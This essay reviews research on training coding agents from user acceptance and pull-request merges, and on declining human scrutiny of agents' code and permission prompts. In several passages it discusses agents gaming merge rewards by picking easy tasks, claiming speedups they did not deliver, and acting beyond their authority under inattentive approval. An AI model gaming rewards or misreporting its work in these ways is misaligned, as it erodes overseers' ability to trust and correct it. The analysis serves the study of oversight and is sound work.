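GitHub optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, according to its article *The road to better completions*. For example, a suggestion that closes a bracket is easy to accept but saves almost no work. GitHub therefore began to optimise for accepted and retained characters as well, a measure of how much suggested text stays in the code. A newer model raised that measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

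An early version of GitHub's completion model, trained with reinforcement learning, produced overlong completions padded with comments, so GitHub added penalties for unnecessary comments. The training rewarded quality, relevance and helpfulness, but GitHub does not say whether it also used live acceptance as a reward.

For Copilot's next edit suggestions, a feature similar to Tab, GitHub uses a large reasoning model as the grader during training. It considers user acceptance afterwards, in A/B tests that help decide which version to ship. This also selects for acceptance, but much more weakly than training on it directly. GitHub tried nearly thirty candidates in the summer of 2025 without finding a replacement for its May model, and the November release then won in A/B testing.

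The results resemble Tab's. The last column below multiplies the two reported changes, assuming that both are relative and that the numbers of opportunities to make a suggestion were equal.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
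| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

In three of the four releases, the acceptance rate rose by about a quarter while the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) similarly reports that a filter that hid weak suggestions raised acceptance rates by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, but lowered the share of code that came from completions. *Mellum* (2025) explains that JetBrains, which makes code editors, tracks both numbers when it evaluates its completion model. An agent rewarded for its merge rate could raise that rate in the same way, by taking on only easy tasks.

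Tencent trains its CodeBuddy assistant on the code that users end up with. When CodeBuddy suggests a completion, the system records the code before and after the cursor and tracks changes between them. Once the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system treats the code between those two points as the completion the model should have suggested. Another model trims it to the length of a single suggestion, and filters remove invalid code and unsafe content such as passwords. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the acceptance rate inside the company rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months.

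With this method, the model learns a lot when a user corrects a mistake, because the correction shows what the code should have been. But if the user accepts a flawed suggestion without looking closely, the flaw remains and the model learns to imitate its own mistake. Dong and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that developers sometimes settle for a quick "compromise", yet they call acceptance rate "un-gamifiable", which is hard to reconcile with GitHub's experience. The internal result also compares different months, so some of the rise could be due to users becoming more willing to accept suggestions. Outside users accepted 37.55% of the new model's suggestions, compared with 25.01% of the older model's.

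Two other companies measured the benefit without relying on acceptance. One is Augment Code, which makes a coding assistant. It trained a reward model on how developers edit text as they work, using data from its own staff and volunteers. According to *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (Dong, 2024), this improved accuracy on an internal benchmark about as much as doubling the size of the model.

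The Qwen Team used logged conversations between its company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. A language model labelled the users' replies. Of the replies that followed work by the assistant, 76.6% were neutral, mostly with users moving on to the next request, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. The team then trained a coding model to favour work that users had approved of and avoid work they had complained about. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes scored by automated tests, this model solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for one trained to imitate all the logged work.

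This is good evidence that users' reactions contain information about correctness. The method is also fairly cautious about silence, since the labelling model was instructed to choose "neutral" when in doubt. A flaw that users missed would often be labelled neutral. The model would still learn to imitate it, but without the added reinforcement of a positive reward. The engineers were experienced, though, and the training used a fixed set of past conversations, so their standards could not slip in response to the new model.

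Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has used data from individual Copilot subscribers for training unless they opt out. The data includes which outputs they accept or modify. GitHub excludes business and enterprise customers. It says that training on similar data from Microsoft employees had already increased acceptance rates in several languages, but it has not explained how it turns an acceptance into a training signal.

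### Training on pull requests that people have already merged

Offline training, which uses a fixed collection of past pull requests, often relies on merge decisions. In *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 16.4 million GitHub pull requests and discarded unmerged ones, bots' work, and changes that touched no real source code. They trained a model to reproduce about 2 million of the rest. After further training on worked examples, the model solved 12.3 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than the baseline.

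The model imitates every change that passed the filter, without any reward, and past reviewers did part of the filtering. Zhu and colleagues check that each edit reproduces the merged code exactly, but this doesn't establish whether the merged code was right. If a project's reviewers were careless in some year, the data includes their mistakes along with other reviewers' good decisions.

Offline training breaks the feedback loop, at least for a single model. The reviewers made their decisions before the model existed, so it could not have influenced them. The loop could slowly return as training sets include newer pull requests, many of them written by agents. Zhu and colleagues remove work from automated accounts, but this filter would probably miss code that an agent wrote and a developer submitted under their own name.

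Merged code also lacks much of what an assistant needs to learn. GitHub first trained its next-edit model on internal pull requests, and that version did worse than an ordinary language model. It tended not to edit unfinished code and often suggested nothing. GitHub blamed the data, which showed finished changes without the steps that led to them and included almost no cases where the right choice was to leave the code alone.

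Wang and colleagues trained a critic partly on merge outcomes, which is the closest published example of using the merge decision as a training label. They used the critic offline to choose among an agent's attempts and to select examples for further training. Critics trained only on benchmark results scored 0.45 to 0.48 at predicting what happened to real work, where 0.5 is chance. Real outcomes evidently contain information that benchmarks lack, so companies have a reason to use merges as a reward.

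No developer has disclosed using the merge decision as a live reward. GitHub is well placed to do it, since it runs a coding agent and the site where people merge the agent's work, but it did not list merges among its training data in April 2026. All known cases of live training use smaller decisions, usually made within minutes or hours by the person who asked for the code.

Merges might be a better signal. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but "crisper" as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result rather than individual edits. But a finished result can contain hundreds of changed lines that nobody watched the agent write, and the reviewer has to find any flaws in one sitting.

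## Do people review agents' code less strictly as they see more of it?

A reviewer who has approved fifty of an agent's changes without regret may well read the next one less closely. Psychologists call this habituation, a decline in attention caused by repeated exposure to similar, mostly harmless cases. It is hard to tell apart from justified trust, where the reviewer checks less because the agent has proved reliable. Approvals rise in both cases, and also when the agent improves while reviewers read as carefully as before.

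The main evidence comes from public GitHub projects, permission prompts in Claude Code, and one software company that set out to double its output. All of it concerns the loop's third link, which is how closely people check agents' work.

### Four hundred reviewers on GitHub

Yu and colleagues took their reviews from AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened between January and July 2025 in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks). They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten of these pull requests and who wrote 11,429 reviews in total. Approvals rose from 30.1% of each person's earlier reviews to 36.8% of their later ones. Because the comparison follows the same people over time, strict reviewers leaving and lenient ones arriving cannot explain the rise.

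Yu and colleagues divided the reviewers' histories into tenths and found that approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. These rates are far below typical merge rates because GitHub reviewers can also comment without giving a verdict, and one pull request can get several reviews. Requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, so reviews with comments but no verdict fell from about 61% to 52%. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less approving.

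Reviewers also left 22% fewer inline comments (those attached to particular lines of code) per review, down from 1.01 to 0.79. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this includes the time a pull request spent in the queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

In January 2025, reviewers in the projects that Yu and colleagues compared approved 30.7% of agents' pull requests and 37.8% of human ones. By June the human rate had fallen to 29.1%, and by July the agents' rate had risen to 41.7%. Since the human rate fell, reviewers were not becoming more lenient toward everyone. The agents' pull requests had not become smaller either, so shorter changes do not explain the rise in their approval rate.

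But the same pattern would appear if the agents had improved, and all four main agents in the dataset received updates during 2025. In the earlier model, with strict reviewers and an agent that gets 60% of its changes right, a rise of 6.7 points in the merge rate could mean either that the agent now gets 70% right or that the false-accept rate has gone from 0.20 to 0.37. Without a measure of code quality, Yu and colleagues cannot rule out that the agents improved.

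Yu and colleagues still lean toward habituation as the explanation, mainly because of the comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points left about half a comment fewer per review, while those whose rate barely moved commented about as much as before. The researchers argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agent would have kept inspecting its work as closely. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a comment count measures how many problems people reported, not how many lines they read. Someone who reads every line will also approve more and comment less if the pull requests are better.

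Yu and colleagues modelled approval using both a reviewer's experience and the calendar date, and found that experience predicted approval but the date hardly did. A new version of an agent reaches everyone at about the same time, so any improvement it brings should appear as an effect of the date.

However, people also get better at using agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports fewer comments in later quarters of development and suggests that developers had learned to write better instructions and give agents more suitable tasks. If the person who reviews the code also assigns the tasks, the code could improve as that person gains experience, even if they review it just as attentively.

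In a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for habituation in the wording of review comments. They expected habituated reviewers to write vaguer and more formulaic comments. They measured the variety of the vocabulary in 10,104 comments by the same group of reviewers, the unpredictability of the words, how often a comment referred to specific code, and whether it asked for something. None of the four measures declined steadily as reviewers gained experience. The average comment was about 17.5 words long at both the lowest and highest levels of experience.

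The reviewers wrote fewer comments, but their comments were as specific as before. This is some evidence against the idea that they were reviewing without paying attention, although a reviewer who approves most changes with little scrutiny could still write a careful comment on the occasional one that looks wrong.

Yu, Liu and Zhang did find a change, using a more sensitive method. They converted each comment into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Most reviewers' later comments were further from their earlier ones than expected by chance, but different reviewers drifted in different directions. The drift could come from working on another part of the project as easily as from carelessness.

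A classifier that used these distances to pick out late comments scored 0.74 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but labelling every comment "late" would have scored 0.71. Yu and colleagues describe the overall shift in approvals as small, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and write that defect rates after the merge, which AIDev does not include, would be the cleanest test.

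### What reviewers report about themselves

Reviewers tend to describe themselves as stricter with AI-written code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. The researchers asked how likely each person was to accept various changes without further explanation if the automated checks passed.

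For a refactor, which should reorganise code without changing its behaviour, 52.3% of respondents were likely to accept a human's work and 19.7% an AI's. There was a gap even for documentation, at 85.4% against 66.9%. The gap did not depend noticeably on how long people had been reviewing code. Many respondents also described new habits, such as running the code themselves or checking whether the tests tested anything.

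Rahman and colleagues warn that their questions probably exaggerate the gap, because the AI version of the question always came second and specifically mentioned human explanation. A one-time survey also cannot show whether the same people used to be stricter. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a hint about this. People who had reviewed more AI work showed a slightly smaller gap in initial trust between human and AI work, but the correlation was only −0.13 and borderline statistically significant.

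People may also misjudge how thoroughly they review code. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an eye-tracking study of developers reviewing code. They looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall, so their behaviour did not match their stated intentions.

These surveys are compatible with the GitHub data. The GitHub reviewers started out more suspicious of agents than of people, and a reviewer can become less strict with agents every month and still be strict with them overall. Asking reviewers whether they are careful is therefore a poor way to tell whether they have become more lenient.

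### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Stronger evidence of fading attention comes from permission prompts rather than code review. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user's permission before it takes actions such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most commands are harmless and should be approved.

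Anthropic therefore tested how people respond to a command they should refuse. It hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

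Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command they were asked to approve. A classifier that Anthropic built to replace the approval prompts blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed 6 that testers had refused.

The testers also got worse over a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Their false-accept rate therefore rose from roughly 0.83 to 0.95. This rise cannot be due to the agent improving, because the experimenters made sure that every one of these commands was dangerous. The swapped prompt worked like a seeded flaw, a known defect placed in a review queue to measure how often reviewers catch it.

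The decline may partly reflect that testers who click through quickly see more prompts and so are more likely to reach the fiftieth. Anthropic does not report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and people tend to miss rare targets anyway, such as a single dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones. Anthropic was also making a case for its classifier, which it was about to turn on by default.

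Some outside evidence supports the general finding. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's authority.

Anthropic also doesn't give the share of safe commands that its testers refused. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the testers became more willing to approve any command as the session went on or became worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. In the earlier model, the second problem damages a training signal more.

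#### How approving a command differs from reviewing code

A permission prompt usually concerns a single action and interrupts a developer in the middle of a task. A developer may see dozens or hundreds in a day. A pull request arrives as finished work, with a description and often test results, and the reviewer can read it later. People seem to treat larger decisions differently. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans also contain more to disagree with, so closer attention doesn't explain all of the difference.

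Reviewing code carefully does not make people careful about approving commands. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the rest, 67% did, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The 5% figure therefore should not be applied to pull requests. It shows how far attention can fall within a single session, under conditions that encourage people to approve without looking closely.

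Wu and colleagues also found that, of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after they accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. This fits poorly with the idea that visible trouble restores attention. However, hearing about someone else's incident may have less effect than cleaning up after one's own, and the survey cannot show whether the knowledge or the habit came first.

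#### Signs of justified trust

Experienced users do not simply stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changed with experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

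Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. Some of the trust also appears justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

The interruptions are good evidence that people are still present, but weaker evidence that they are catching mistakes. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. When an agent asks for fewer approvals, people also have fewer natural moments to speak up, so they would interrupt more even if they were no more vigilant.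 And users can only interrupt over problems they can see while the agent works. In the web shop example, the code that skips customers would look like ordinary error handling as it scrolled past.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their merged pull requests within a year with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. The company roughly reached its goal in the tenth month.

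By then the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times what it was in early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled. He and colleagues separate substantive reviews, in which a person wrote at least one comment, from silent approvals, which have no written comment.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
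| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Substantive human review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all of the decline in human review was in reviews with comments. Among pull requests that a person reviewed, the share that received only an approval without comments rose from about 56% to 69%.

The records of individual reviewers suggest that they were short of time, rather than habituated to agents' code and no longer expecting to find problems. The median reviewer wrote about three substantive reviews a month both before and after the change, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. People were doing as much careful reviewing as before, or at least as much commenting, and approved the extra pull requests without comment. Adding reviewers would help with a shortage of time, but not necessarily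 with habituation.

Reviewers also did not review AI-written code less strictly than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company had labelled as AI-authored were no less likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. This differs from the GitHub data, where the rise in approvals was specific to agents. The findings do not directly conflict, because He and colleagues compared AI-labelled work with other work, while Yu and colleagues followed how reviewers changed with experience. By the end, about 90% of the company's pull requests had the AI label, so there was little other work to compare them with.

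#### Reverts and follow-up fixes stayed flat

If lighter review had let much more bad code through, the company should have had to undo or repair more of it. He and his colleagues found no sign of either. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which are changes that undo a merged one, declined slightly across the company and did not rise among developers who took up AI. The number of reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, less than the 1.8 for pull requests as a whole.

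To measure repairs, He and colleagues checked how often developers whose pull request had been merged opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. Bug fixes were about 5 percentage points more common after AI-labelled work. But people who use AI a lot are busier in general, so the researchers also checked how often a new feature followed, which bad code should not affect. New features were also about 5 points more common. They estimated the difference between the two effects at 0.3 points after seven days and 0.6 points after 14, both well within what chance could produce.

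These results deserve as much weight as the decline in review. They cover a large number of changes at a company that was merging code faster than ever, and both measures agree. If reviewers had been the only thing preventing a large increase in broken code, some of that increase should have appeared in these results.

Still, both measures would miss many flaws. Somebody has to notice a flaw before reverting the change, and a team may repair bad code with a new change instead. The follow-up measure leaves out fixes by anyone other than the original author and fixes made after two weeks, and He and colleagues could not check whether a fix touched the same files. The company may also have applied its AI label more readily to safer changes.

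However, bug-fix pull requests per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests in general. Developers may have been working through a backlog of old bugs, which AI makes easier to fix, or repairing new ones. The company's issue tracker might show which, but it was not part of the data. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that problems could still emerge more slowly.

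Automated reviewers may also have caught some of the problems that people no longer looked for. That would be good for the company, but it would change what a merge means as a training label, because merges there increasingly reflected whether an AI reviewer had flagged problems. An agent rewarded for merges would then be learning partly to pass another model's review, and AI reviewers also miss some kinds of problems.

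The merge rate drifted down from 91% to 85% while human review declined, so a team watching for a suspicious rise in merges would not have seen one. Greater leniency should raise the merge rate if nothing else changes, so something else must have changed. Perhaps developers had become more willing to abandon a pull request that had taken them little effort.

### From less scrutiny to more errors

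The evidence that people scrutinize pull requests less is fairly strong at the company, where a much smaller share of changes got a written comment from a person. The GitHub evidence is suggestive, because better code would also attract fewer comments. Neither study shows that reviewers accepted a larger share of the flawed changes, because nobody had established which changes were flawed. In the Claude Code experiment, people did let more dangerous commands through as they saw more prompts, but they were approving commands rather than reviewing pull requests, and they were testers with no stake in the code.

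Reviewers could also have grown more lenient on pull requests while reverts stayed flat, even if reverts were a perfect record of bad merges. Suppose that an agent improves from 60% to 80% correct changes while its reviewers' false-accept rate rises from 0.20 to 0.40. Out of every 100 pull requests, 8 flawed ones get merged both before and after. If the true-accept rate stays at 0.90, flawed changes fall from 13% to 10% of all merges, and the share of merges that get reverted could fall too.

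In that case the reviewers' trust would be fairly reasonable, since they would spend less effort on each change and the company would merge a slightly better mix of code. But an agent training on those merges would be rewarded for 40% of its flawed changes instead of 20%, and its incentive to be correct, a − f, would shrink from 0.70 to 0.50. Reviewers can therefore be right to relax even as their approvals become a worse reward for training.

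## How much does a merge say about whether code is correct?

A merge is evidence that a change is correct only if reviewers accept correct changes more readily than flawed ones. The strength of that evidence is the ratio of the true-accept rate, a, to the false-accept rate, f. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a merged change is correct = (a/f) × odds before review.

The agent in the earlier model gets 60% of its changes right, so the odds that a change is correct are 1.5 to 1 before review. Strict reviewers multiply these odds by 4.5 and lenient ones by only 1.9, so 87% of merged changes are correct under strict review and 74% under lenient review. Someone who merges everything without reading it multiplies the odds by 1, so the share stays at 60%.

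### Merges without a recorded review

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' pull requests in the AIDev dataset with 174,567 that people wrote in the same projects over the same period. Of the merged pull requests that a person opened with an agent's help, 79% had no comment or review from anyone but the author, compared with 20% of merged pull requests written without an agent.

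The share was highest, at 87%, for contributors who had written none of the project's existing code. (The paper's abstract gives about 80% for this group, but the paper's counts are 11,817 out of 13,618.) This reverses the pattern for work done without an agent, where newcomers got more reviews than established contributors. Gao and colleagues suspect that newcomers give agents easy tasks, but they did not test this.

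Suppose that those 79% of merges were unchecked, that strict reviewers handled the rest, and that the agent's work was equally good in both groups. If the agent is right 60% of the time, about 66% of its merged changes would be correct, so a merge would add very little information beyond the agent's average.

The real figure may well be higher, because people can read code without leaving a comment. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the submitter also did the merging in 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of human ones. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) explains that such merges are hard to classify because the person who merges an agent's work is an independent reviewer if the agent is considered the author, but is approving their own work if the agent is considered a tool.

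Busy projects also weigh heavily in Gao and colleagues' total. When *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* gave every project equal weight, the average project merged 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of human ones without human review. The typical project therefore merges the two without review at similar rates, while some busy projects probably merge many agents' pull requests with no recorded review. A trainer who collected merges would get many from those busy projects.

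Some recorded reviews come from agents rather than people. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) looked at projects that receive pull requests from both agents and people. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a review, but 58% of those had been reviewed only by other agents. About 30% of the agents' pull requests therefore had a recorded review by a person. A quarter of people's comments were instructions to an agent.

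### The project's history predicts a merge better than the tests do

*Merged, Not Measured* examines 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful. Projects had decided on 1,105 of them and merged 57% of those. The researchers compared the merged and rejected pull requests to find out how they differed.

| Group of fixes | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Project had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests | 33% |
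| Project had merged 40–90% of them | 57% |
| Project had merged over 90% of them | 84% |
| Project had never received a pull request from this agent | 37% |
| Project had merged 20 or more from this agent | 70% |
| Fix changed a test | 55% |
| Fix changed no test | 58% |

The first three rows cover only projects that had already decided on other agents' pull requests. Tests made no detectable difference to whether a fix was merged, even when they measured speed. Agents had included a measurement in 15% of the merged fixes and 20% of the rejected ones, but the gap was not significant after the researchers accounted for which agent wrote each fix.

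In one case, OpenAI's Codex wrote a change meant to stop an audio player from recalculating a spectrogram (a picture of the sound's frequencies) by storing the result. The project's owner merged the 19-line change without comment four minutes after opening it. The new code checks a stored value that it never sets, so it still recalculates the frequencies every time.

A project's merge history may reflect better fixes rather than bias, since some projects may give agents clearer tasks or have code that agents handle well. The researchers could not separate this from a habit of merging, because they had no measure of correctness for all 1,262 fixes.

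The code also mattered to some extent. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones, which suggests that maintainers prefer a fix that replaces code to one that adds a new mechanism. The researchers showed a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each pair by the same agent in the same project, without telling it which fix was merged and which was rejected. It picked the merged one in 33 pairs, though its training data may have included these public pull requests.

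With a merge reward, differences in projects' merge rates would affect what the agent learns. If a trainer compared every outcome with the overall merge rate of 57%, the average fix would have an advantage of +0.27 in the projects with the highest merge rates and −0.24 in those with the lowest. Training would then reinforce whatever the agent happened to do in projects with high merge rates. Comparing each outcome with the same project's average would remove much of this effect, and the researchers recommend a similar control when merges are used to measure quality.

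### Agents' merge rates against people's

Agents' merge rates range from about half the human rate to slightly above it, depending on the comparison. The most favourable comparison comes from *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), a study of the files that configure servers and cloud services. Its figure is for pull requests that did not disclose an agent's involvement.

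| Comparison | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, opened by a person with an agent's help | 81% | 83% |
| Gao and colleagues, opened by the agent's own account | 55% | 83% |
| Watanabe and colleagues, same authors and projects | 84% | 91% |
| *Merged, Not Measured*, five projects | 41% | 80% |
| *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* | 87% | 79% |

The last comparison reverses when agents and people work in the same project, where agents' merge rate is 4 points lower than people's. Agents had a higher rate overall because more of their work went to projects that merge readily.

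The large gap in the five projects arose instead mostly because human authors could merge their own pull requests. Nearly all of the agents' pull requests there came from Devin, an agent that submits work under its own account. Someone other than the author approved 35% of agents' pull requests and 53% of people's, and projects merged nearly all of the approved ones. Without an approval, projects still merged 61% of people's pull requests but only 12% of agents'. If only merges by someone other than the author are counted, the merge rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people.

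Two changes submitted to the crewAI project come close to a controlled experiment, because they made the same edit and only one was merged. Devin submitted the first, which deleted two lines that, by its account, duplicated results in the prompt to a language model. It received an AI-written comment but no approval, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later, a human developer submitted a change that deleted the same two lines. A colleague approved it within seven minutes, and the author merged it seven minutes after that. If merges were used as training labels, the same edit would be labeled 0 the first time and 1 the second.

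### What happened when researchers ran the merged code

Others can check an agent's claim that it made a program faster. *Merged, Not Measured* rebuilt 30 merged fixes and timed them against the code they had replaced, using three workload sizes and running each version 12 times at each size. A fix counted as a success only if it cut running time by at least 5%, the reduction was larger than chance would explain, and it achieved any improvement the pull request had claimed.

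Of the 30 fixes, 18 succeeded and 3 brought a smaller improvement than claimed. The other 9 showed no significant gain or made things worse, including 3 that were slower than the old code.

The researchers also generated new tests for the changed lines and ran them on both versions. In 14 of the 30 fixes, the new code behaved differently in a way the description did not mention, on inputs that the fix's own tests never reached. In 10 of those 14, the new code failed or gave a different result on inputs it was supposed to handle. One search function missed entries added in descending order. A rate limiter, which should block clients that send too many requests, let a blocked client through once more than 1,024 clients were active.

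These counts do not show how the successes and the behaviour changes overlap, so anywhere from 4 to 16 of the 30 fixes could have delivered the gain without an unmentioned change in behaviour. The agents' own tests would have been little help to a reviewer. In 17 of the 28 fixes where the tests ran on the old code, the old code passed too, so a pass did not show that the fix had achieved anything.

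The researchers sampled only fixes that change a test and that they could build and time reliably. This favours small changes whose gains easily disappear, so the failure rate may be lower among merged performance fixes in general. The rate may be lower still for ordinary bug fixes, since a reviewer can often see from the code that a crash is gone but has to run a program to know that it is faster.

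The researchers also tried to run a sample of 30 rejected fixes for which the agent had reported a measurement, and got 23 to run. In 6, the improvement was at least half of what the agent had claimed. In 4 it was smaller, and in 13 there was none.

The researchers selected the two groups differently and held them to different standards, so they warn against comparing 18 out of 30 with 6 out of 23 and concluding that maintainers choose well. They timed the rejected fixes only three times per version, and for 16 of the 23 an AI agent had to make up the workload. The results therefore don't give an estimate of a or f, which would require testing random samples of merged and rejected fixes in the same way.

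### Rejections are noisy too

In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) manually examined 717 agent pull requests, 353 rejected and 364 merged. For each rejection, they looked for a reason in the comments, the automated checks and how the pull request closed.

Only 35.7% of the rejections were clear failures by the agent, such as code that broke the tests or did not work. Another 31.2% were for workflow reasons, such as a change duplicating another one or being inactive for too long. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), which also relied on reading by hand, the reason was unknown for most rejections. In *Merged, Not Measured*, it was unknown for 61% of the rejected performance fixes, and 37 of the 480 rejections came from Devin closing its own pull requests with a standard message about inactivity.

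If some pull requests close for reasons unrelated to the code, a and f shrink by the same proportion, and so does the gap between them, which the agent learns from. In the larger set from which Peralta and colleagues drew their sample, projects rejected 37% of pull requests. At that rate, rejections for workflow reasons would make up about 12% of all pull requests and narrow the strict reviewers' gap from 0.70 to 0.62. If the unexplained rejections were also unrelated to the code, the gap would be 0.53. The ratio a/f would not change, so a merge would be just as strong evidence that code is correct, but a rejection would be much weaker evidence that it is incorrect.

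The merged pull requests in the sample were not much easier to interpret. In 79.1% of them, Peralta and colleagues found no sign that a reviewer had asked for revisions or changed the code. In 7.7%, the agent revised its work after feedback. In another 7.7%, a reviewer added their own changes before merging, so a merge reward would give the agent credit for a person's corrections.

### What attentive maintainers catch

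METR's blind review of 296 agent pull requests shows how much a trainer could learn from a merge if every reviewer were careful. METR paid the maintainers who did the reviews by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The pull requests were attempts at 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and for the main analysis the maintainers saw only those that had passed the benchmark's automated tests.

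Maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes they reviewed that their projects had already merged. METR divided the agents' scores by this rate to adjust for disagreement among reviewers. If maintainers would merge 34% of an agent's solutions, for example, its adjusted score is 50%. On this scale, agents scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests.

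METR estimates that if a project merged every change that passed its tests, a careful maintainer would have sent back about half of them. Some of the changes sent back fell short only on code quality, so the result shows how much strict review adds to tests, but not how much of that concerns correctness.

The balance between functional errors and poor code quality also shifted from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its test-passing solutions functionally wrong. Many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed them with Claude Opus 4 and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models on code quality.

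The newest of these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in September 2025, so the figure of one half may not hold for later agents. METR expects that better prompting and a chance to respond to feedback would resolve many of the problems. The maintainers' scores also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but this difference was not significant when METR included only models that had been the best of their time.

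The conditions differed from everyday review in ways that could bias the result in either direction. The maintainers worked without the usual automated checks, which made their task harder, but METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which made it easier for the agents to pass. The original human solutions changed only about 17 lines on average, so the maintainers had much less to read than in many real pull requests.

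### What merged code looks like afterwards

In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) checked 1,210 agent-written bug fixes that Python projects had merged. They scanned each project before and after the merge with SonarQube, a program that searches code for suspicious patterns without running it. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new problem.

Most of the 1,190 problems were maintainability issues, such as repeated text or overly complicated functions. SonarQube classified only 48 as bugs, but it put 41 of those in its most severe category. Nearly half of the bugs were calls that passed the wrong number of arguments to a function, which can crash a Python program when it reaches that line.

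Cynthia and colleagues did not examine human fixes, so the 16% may be no worse than usual. Some of the other 84% may still be incorrect, because SonarQube does not check whether a fix solves the problem. The web shop's fix that skips customers could pass SonarQube's checks, since nothing is wrong with its form.

Agents may also write code that the project already has. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, compared each new function in 617 crewAI pull requests with the functions already in the project, using a model that places code with similar meaning close together. They scored each pull request by its closest match. The average score was 0.29 for agents and 0.15 for people, a ratio of 1.87. Such duplicates can work well at first, but someone who later fixes a bug in one copy may overlook the other.

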